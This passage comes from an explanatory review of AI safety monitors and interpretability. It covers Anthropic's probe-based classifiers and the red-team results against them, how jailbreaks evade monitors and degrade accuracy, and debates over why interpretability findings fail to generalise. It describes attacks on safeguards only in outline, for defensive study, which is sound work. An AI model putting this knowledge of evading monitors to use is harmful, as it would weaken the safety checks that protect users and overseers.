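| One classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

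Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the system with the probe. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. This is much stronger evidence than a score on a fixed test set, because the attackers chose their prompts in response to the system's refusals.

This result doesn't establish that the probe made the system harder to beat. If attempts had exposed vulnerabilities at the same rate as in the two-stage system without a probe, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 on average, with about a 48% chance of one or none. Even at the oldest system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. The real uncertainty is greater because these calculations treat attempts as independent, and they aren't. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions partway through the series, and the systems protected different Claude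 models. The evidence for a saving is far clearer, since the system with the probe cost an eighth as much to run as the two-stage system without one and performed at least roughly as well.

A reward programme can also end before anyone able to find a jailbreak has tried. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system that had no probe, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found a range of vulnerabilities in the company's classifiers before and after deployment.

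Anthropic's announcement of the new system, *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, claims that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. The published experiments don't test this claim separately, since the paid attackers faced the probe and the language model together. In the earlier study, Cunningham and colleagues warned that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are part of the model being attacked. No one has publicly tested which view is right.

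The techniques attackers use to get past a monitor can also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreak techniques to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. This loss of accuracy offers some protection, but the researchers expect attackers to find techniques that reduce accuracy less.

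### Which parts the companies have deployed

*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly research review, notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently arrived at similar designs, in which a probe that needs little compute runs before a language model that needs much more. Public evidence of deployment is uneven, and Google has confirmed that it uses misuse probes in Gemini but has not said which design.

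Anthropic ran its probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues call this a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores traffic without acting on it, but they also say that the system guards Sonnet 4.5. In its announcement, Anthropic simply calls it deployment and reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests. That is the drop from the 0.38% Anthropic had published for its original classifiers to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when measured against the newer version of those classifiers in the table, and the two-stage system without a probe refused even fewer requests.

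The current models' protections are harder to determine. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, which leaves open whether they include a probe. For Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, Anthropic describes cybersecurity classifiers without saying whether any of them read activations. It set them to miss fewer harmful requests than on earlier models, accepting that they would block more harmless ones, and it backs them up with access controls, safety training and later review of traffic. It also invites outside researchers to report new jailbreaks while the model is in use. It has proposed grading each jailbreak by how much it helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, and how easily others could find and use it.

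## Competing explanations of why findings do not carry over

Attackers defeat a monitor by searching for prompts that it misses. But harmful-prompt probes also failed on new datasets, and a circuit derived from one kind of sentence failed on another, when no attacker was involved. Researchers have proposed at least four explanations for these failures, and more than one could be true. The evidence may support only a weaker claim than the one made, or it may fit several mechanisms equally well. The field may have judged its findings by the wrong tests, or large models may have no short and accurate description to find.

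### Evidence too weak for the claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often gather one kind of evidence and draw a conclusion that needs another. They sort questions with the "causal ladder" of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect. Its three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Their main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

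| Rung | Question | What a "yes" supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal is readable from this layer | Whether the model uses this layer to refuse |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal on prompts like those tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, or works on new jailbreaks |
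| Counterfactual | Would this change have made the model refuse this particular jailbreak? | The change would have worked on this prompt | Whether it would work on other prompts |

Let $y$ be refusal and $h$ the activation. Associational studies compare $P(y)$ with $P(y \mid h)$, while interventional studies compare it with $P(y \mid do(h = \tilde h))$, where "do" means that the researcher sets $h$ to a chosen value $\tilde h$. The results can differ completely. If an earlier layer detects harmful intent and passes it to $h$ and to the output by separate routes, $h$ predicts refusal perfectly even though overwriting it has no effect on refusal.

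Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual claim about a neural network requires a model of what should stay fixed. In their view, rerunning a prompt with the same random seed and one activation changed is not enough, even though it allows a comparison that is impossible in medicine, where a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Their argument is most convincing for questions about concepts. Nobody knows exactly what else would be different inside Claude if it had not recognised a test, so subtracting a vector to remove that recognition may change too much or too little.

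Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods used to support them. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used wording that could suggest a stronger kind of evidence than the method provided, such as saying that a model "encodes" something when a probe has only detected it. The figure falls to 47% if conventional phrases like "the circuit" don't count. Language models did most of the scoring and agreed only moderately about the wording. The researchers warn against citing the result as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy.

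They cite the Gemini probe paper as an example of careful wording because it makes associational claims, about detection, and supports them with associational evidence. Yet some of its probes missed most of the attacks in long prompts, so a detector can fail on new data even when nobody has confused correlation with cause. The ladder helps more in explaining the CHIVE results, where the tools mostly showed which concepts were present and the predictor had to work out what an edit would change.

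For failures on new data, Joshi and colleagues turn to transportability, the theory of when a causal result holds in a new population. In the simplest case, an intervention has different effects on different kinds of prompt $z$, but its effect on each kind is the same in the laboratory and in use. Then

$$P_{\text{use}}(y \mid do(\tilde h)) = \sum_z P_{\text{lab}}(y \mid do(\tilde h), z)\; P_{\text{use}}(z)$$

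Suppose a steering vector makes a model refuse 90% of plain harmful requests and 20% of those disguised as stories. If 95% of the laboratory prompts are plain and the rest are stories, the measured refusal rate is 86.5%. If half of the harmful requests in deployment are stories, the rate falls to 55%. A developer could calculate this drop beforehand, but only by knowing that stories matter, testing some, and estimating how common they will be. The calculation can't be done for a kind of prompt that was missing from the laboratory set.

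Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested such predictions in advance. Their framework has mainly classified failures that researchers already knew about.

### Several mechanisms for the same data

A researcher can ask the right question and still be unable to answer it, because the data fit more than one answer. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions together determine a single value for it.

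If a probe's training data contain only harmful how-to questions and harmless statements, a rule that flags harmful prompts and a rule that flags how-to questions will label those data identically.

| Prompt | In training data? | $a$ | $b$ | Harm rule | How-to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I break into my neighbour's house? | yes | 1 | 1 | flag | flag |
| Thank you for dinner last night. | yes | 0 | 0 | pass | pass |
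| How do I bake bread? | no | 0 | 1 | pass | flag |
| Write a plan for robbing my neighbour. | no | 1 | 0 | flag | pass |

The rules agree on every training prompt, and on every held-out prompt of the same two kinds. So do countless mixtures of them. Take a probe with the score

$$s = w\,a + (1-w)\,b$$

that flags a prompt when $s$ is above 0.5. Whenever $a = b$, the score equals $a$, whatever the value of $w$ between 0 and 1. A million more prompts of the same kinds would tell the researcher nothing about $w$. But the bread question, labelled harmless, has a score of $1 - w$ and rules out every $w$ below 0.5. The minimal pairs that Wu and Wei used to build their datasets apply the same remedy to real prompts.

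This explanation fits the harmful-prompt probes well, since each of their training sets came from one harmless source and one harmful source. It also fits the SAE feature for living rooms, because almost every English sentence that mentions a living room also contains the English phrase. It doesn't fit the monitors that failed after fine-tuning. Even if a researcher had known which direction the old model used, fine-tuning could still have moved that direction.

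Data can also leave open how a network computes an undisputed answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to list the possible explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, a circuit's activations were consistent with about 536 ways of interpreting its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total.

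They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might be running it. They tested each candidate set of neurons by overwriting its values with those from another input and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to neurons that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. So in this network, intervening on neurons didn't narrow the explanations down to one either.

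The problem of multiple interpretations grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. In an example that the researchers list in full, four formulas for XOR matched the network. Two of them amount to "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", and they give opposite labels to the same neurons. Most people would call these two formulas one explanation. The number of explanations also fell as the researchers trained a network on more logic gates at once, up to four. Language models are much larger than these toy networks but also learn many more tasks, so these results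 don't show whether language models have more rival explanations or fewer.

Language models show a similar ambiguity. Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits when they repeated their search on the same kind of prompt, so they recommend running it several times and keeping the connections that most runs select. But those circuits were interchangeable, so having several valid circuits does not necessarily make a finding fail on new data. Rival rules that give different answers on future prompts, like the harm rule and the how-to rule, are a greater risk for developers.

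SAEs face the same difficulty because their training has no labels. If a transformation $M$ remixes the features, the decoder can undo the remixing without any change in reconstruction error:

$$\|h - D(E(h))\|^2 = \|h - D(M(M^{-1}(E(h))))\|^2$$

Here $E$ turns an activation into features and $D$ turns features back into an activation. The sparsity penalty rules out many such remixings but doesn't guarantee a single solution. Joshi and colleagues recommend training on pairs of texts that differ in known ways, or in enough ways to separate the concepts. If sentiment and topic always change together in these pairs, the method can't separate them, for the same reason the probe above can't separate harm from how-to questions.

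### Research without a practical check

Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is less concerned with finding the one true explanation. He argues that researchers who aim only to understand a model easily fool themselves, because nothing forces them to notice a mistake. His team spent most of 2024 on SAEs. He doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year, when they tried to improve measures such as reconstruction quality, but he learned more once they began asking what SAEs could do.

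His remedy is to start from a long-term goal, such as making future models believe that they aren't being tested, and choose a proxy task for it. A proxy task can be measured on today's models and should track progress towards the goal. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a task that can show whether they have found anything true and useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) adds a rule called "method minimalism", which is that researchers should begin with simple methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and design new ones only when these fail.

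This view explains why weak findings go unnoticed better than it explains why they are weak. Researchers who never try a tool on a practical task or compare it with a simple alternative won't discover that it adds nothing. Nanda co-wrote the studies of SAE probes and Gemini's misuse probes, so this approach has produced some of the best evidence of failure.

But the harmful-prompt probes were a simple method with a measurable task, and they still failed on other datasets. Joshi and colleagues object to the pragmatic view because, they argue, success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal, as the how-to rule would. A pragmatist could answer that a better proxy, such as a test on datasets left out of training, would solve this without a theory of causes. That is a good answer for changes that a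 developer can anticipate and sample. A theory would be valuable for other changes, but nobody has yet shown that the causal framework predicts them.

Other critics worry about what the field would lose. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argues that people can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the approach "quietly broken" but admits that open-ended research is hard to justify when time seems short. These are reasonable objections to judging all research by its immediate uses, but they have less bearing on whether a developer should trust a particular monitor now.

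### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

Nanda's team found that SAEs performed worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or steer, but were good at suggesting explanations researchers hadn't expected. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that this distinction explains most of the conflicting evidence about SAEs.

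In the tasks where SAEs did badly, the researcher named a concept at the start. Wu and colleagues tested detection of 500 chosen concepts, and four other methods beat the SAE, including a probe on the ordinary activations and asking a language model. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat SAEs at making a model talk about a chosen concept.

Peng and colleagues think these results are unsurprising. An SAE computes its features from the activation, so the features can't contain more information about a concept than the activation does. In practice, the reconstruction loses some of that information. Prompting is hard to beat at steering because developers train models to follow instructions.

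SAEs did well on tasks where the goal is to find an unknown concept. A researcher might want to know what makes people click on a headline, or what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. The answer may be an ordinary idea such as surprise, but it is unknown in the sense that the researcher couldn't have named it beforehand. An SAE provides a long list of candidate concepts to search, which a probe for a single concept can't do.

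Peng and colleagues add that SAEs may still prove useful for known concepts, where some newer results are more positive. Their distinction also suggests that failure to carry over does less harm when SAEs are used to generate hypotheses. A researcher can test an SAE's false hypothesis about a dataset by other means and lose only some time, whereas a user gets an answer to a harmful prompt if an SAE-based monitor misses it.

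The evidence that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts is weaker than the evidence against using them to detect known ones. CHIVE can't settle whether they have an advantage in discovery, because each claim already named the suspected cause. A hidden behaviour in an auditing game is a better example of an unknown concept. SAE features helped an investigator detect one model's bias in that setting, but methods that don't read activations helped more. Researchers should therefore compare SAEs with simple baselines in discovery as well as in detection.

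### Models without short descriptions

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that there is a compact mechanism to discover. They compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists predict from large-scale patterns without tracking every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, a billionth of the size. If such a short explanation were accurate, they argue, developers could probably have built a much simpler model.

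Some critics of mechanistic interpretability accept that researchers can summarise a model's main patterns, but argue that a summary leaves out unusual cases, where dangerous behaviour often occurs. The indirect-object circuit partly supports this argument, since it did fairly well on average but failed badly on its worst prompts. The critics also cite a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers spent months finding components that seemed to carry out one task. Those components performed worse when the researchers changed the task's format slightly.

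One reply is that a developer rarely needs to explain a whole model. A sea breeze has a short explanation even though the weather as a whole does not, and the greater-than circuit held up well even on its worst prompts. Another is that some failures have turned out to be simple. After fine-tuning degraded Duan's probes, a single matrix for each layer was enough to repair them, so the change probably had a compact description. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. This suggests that much of a model's size is redundant, though the smaller model may lose the ability to handle unusual cases.

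Hendrycks recommends representation engineering, an approach he works on that studies patterns of activity across many neurons. But steering vectors and many probes also use such patterns, and both have repeatedly failed in new conditions. Working at a higher level may make a model easier to control without making the results more likely to carry over.

Pragmatists share some of this scepticism. Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. The two sides disagree more about what to do next than about the problem. Hendrycks and Hiscott want fewer resources to go to mechanistic work, while Nanda wants to keep any technique that beats simpler ones at a useful task.

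### Where the predictions differ

The four explanations lead to different advice, and different results would count against each.

| Explanation | What should help findings carry over | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence too weak for the claim | Interventions, with tests of how their effects vary between prompts | Interventional findings carry over no better than correlations |
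| Several mechanisms fit the data | Examples on which the rival rules disagree | Tools built with such examples fail just as often |
| No practical check | Realistic tasks and simple baselines | Tools that win on those tasks do no better in use |
| No short description exists | Longer explanations, or tools that don't need one | A short explanation of a broad ability holds on its worst prompts |

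Evidence from interventions has not reliably predicted which findings carry over so far. Circuits and steering vectors both rest on such evidence, and both often failed on new prompts or models. Ravulapalli and colleagues' probe rests on correlation, yet it transferred well, perhaps because its training data was randomised. This suggests that better data helps more than stronger causal evidence, although the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. Fomin's finding that dataset-specific features didn't account for the gap between results on random splits and held-out datasets is evidence against this.

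The pragmatic prediction is the hardest for outsiders to test because doing so requires error rates from live traffic, and neither Google nor Anthropic has published how many real attacks its probes miss.

A direct test of whether ambiguity or complexity is the main problem would use circuits for one broad ability. If too many circuits fit the data, adding more varied prompts should improve results on the worst-handled prompts without making the circuit larger. If the ability is too complex for a short description, those results should stay poor until the circuit contains much of the model. Rai and colleagues came close to this test when they pooled prompts with two orders of names. The resulting circuit still did poorly on one order, even though the search had included it. This is only weak evidence for complexity, because the search rewarded the overall score rather than the score on the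 worse order. Repeating the search with a reward for the worse order, at several circuit sizes, would give a clearer answer.
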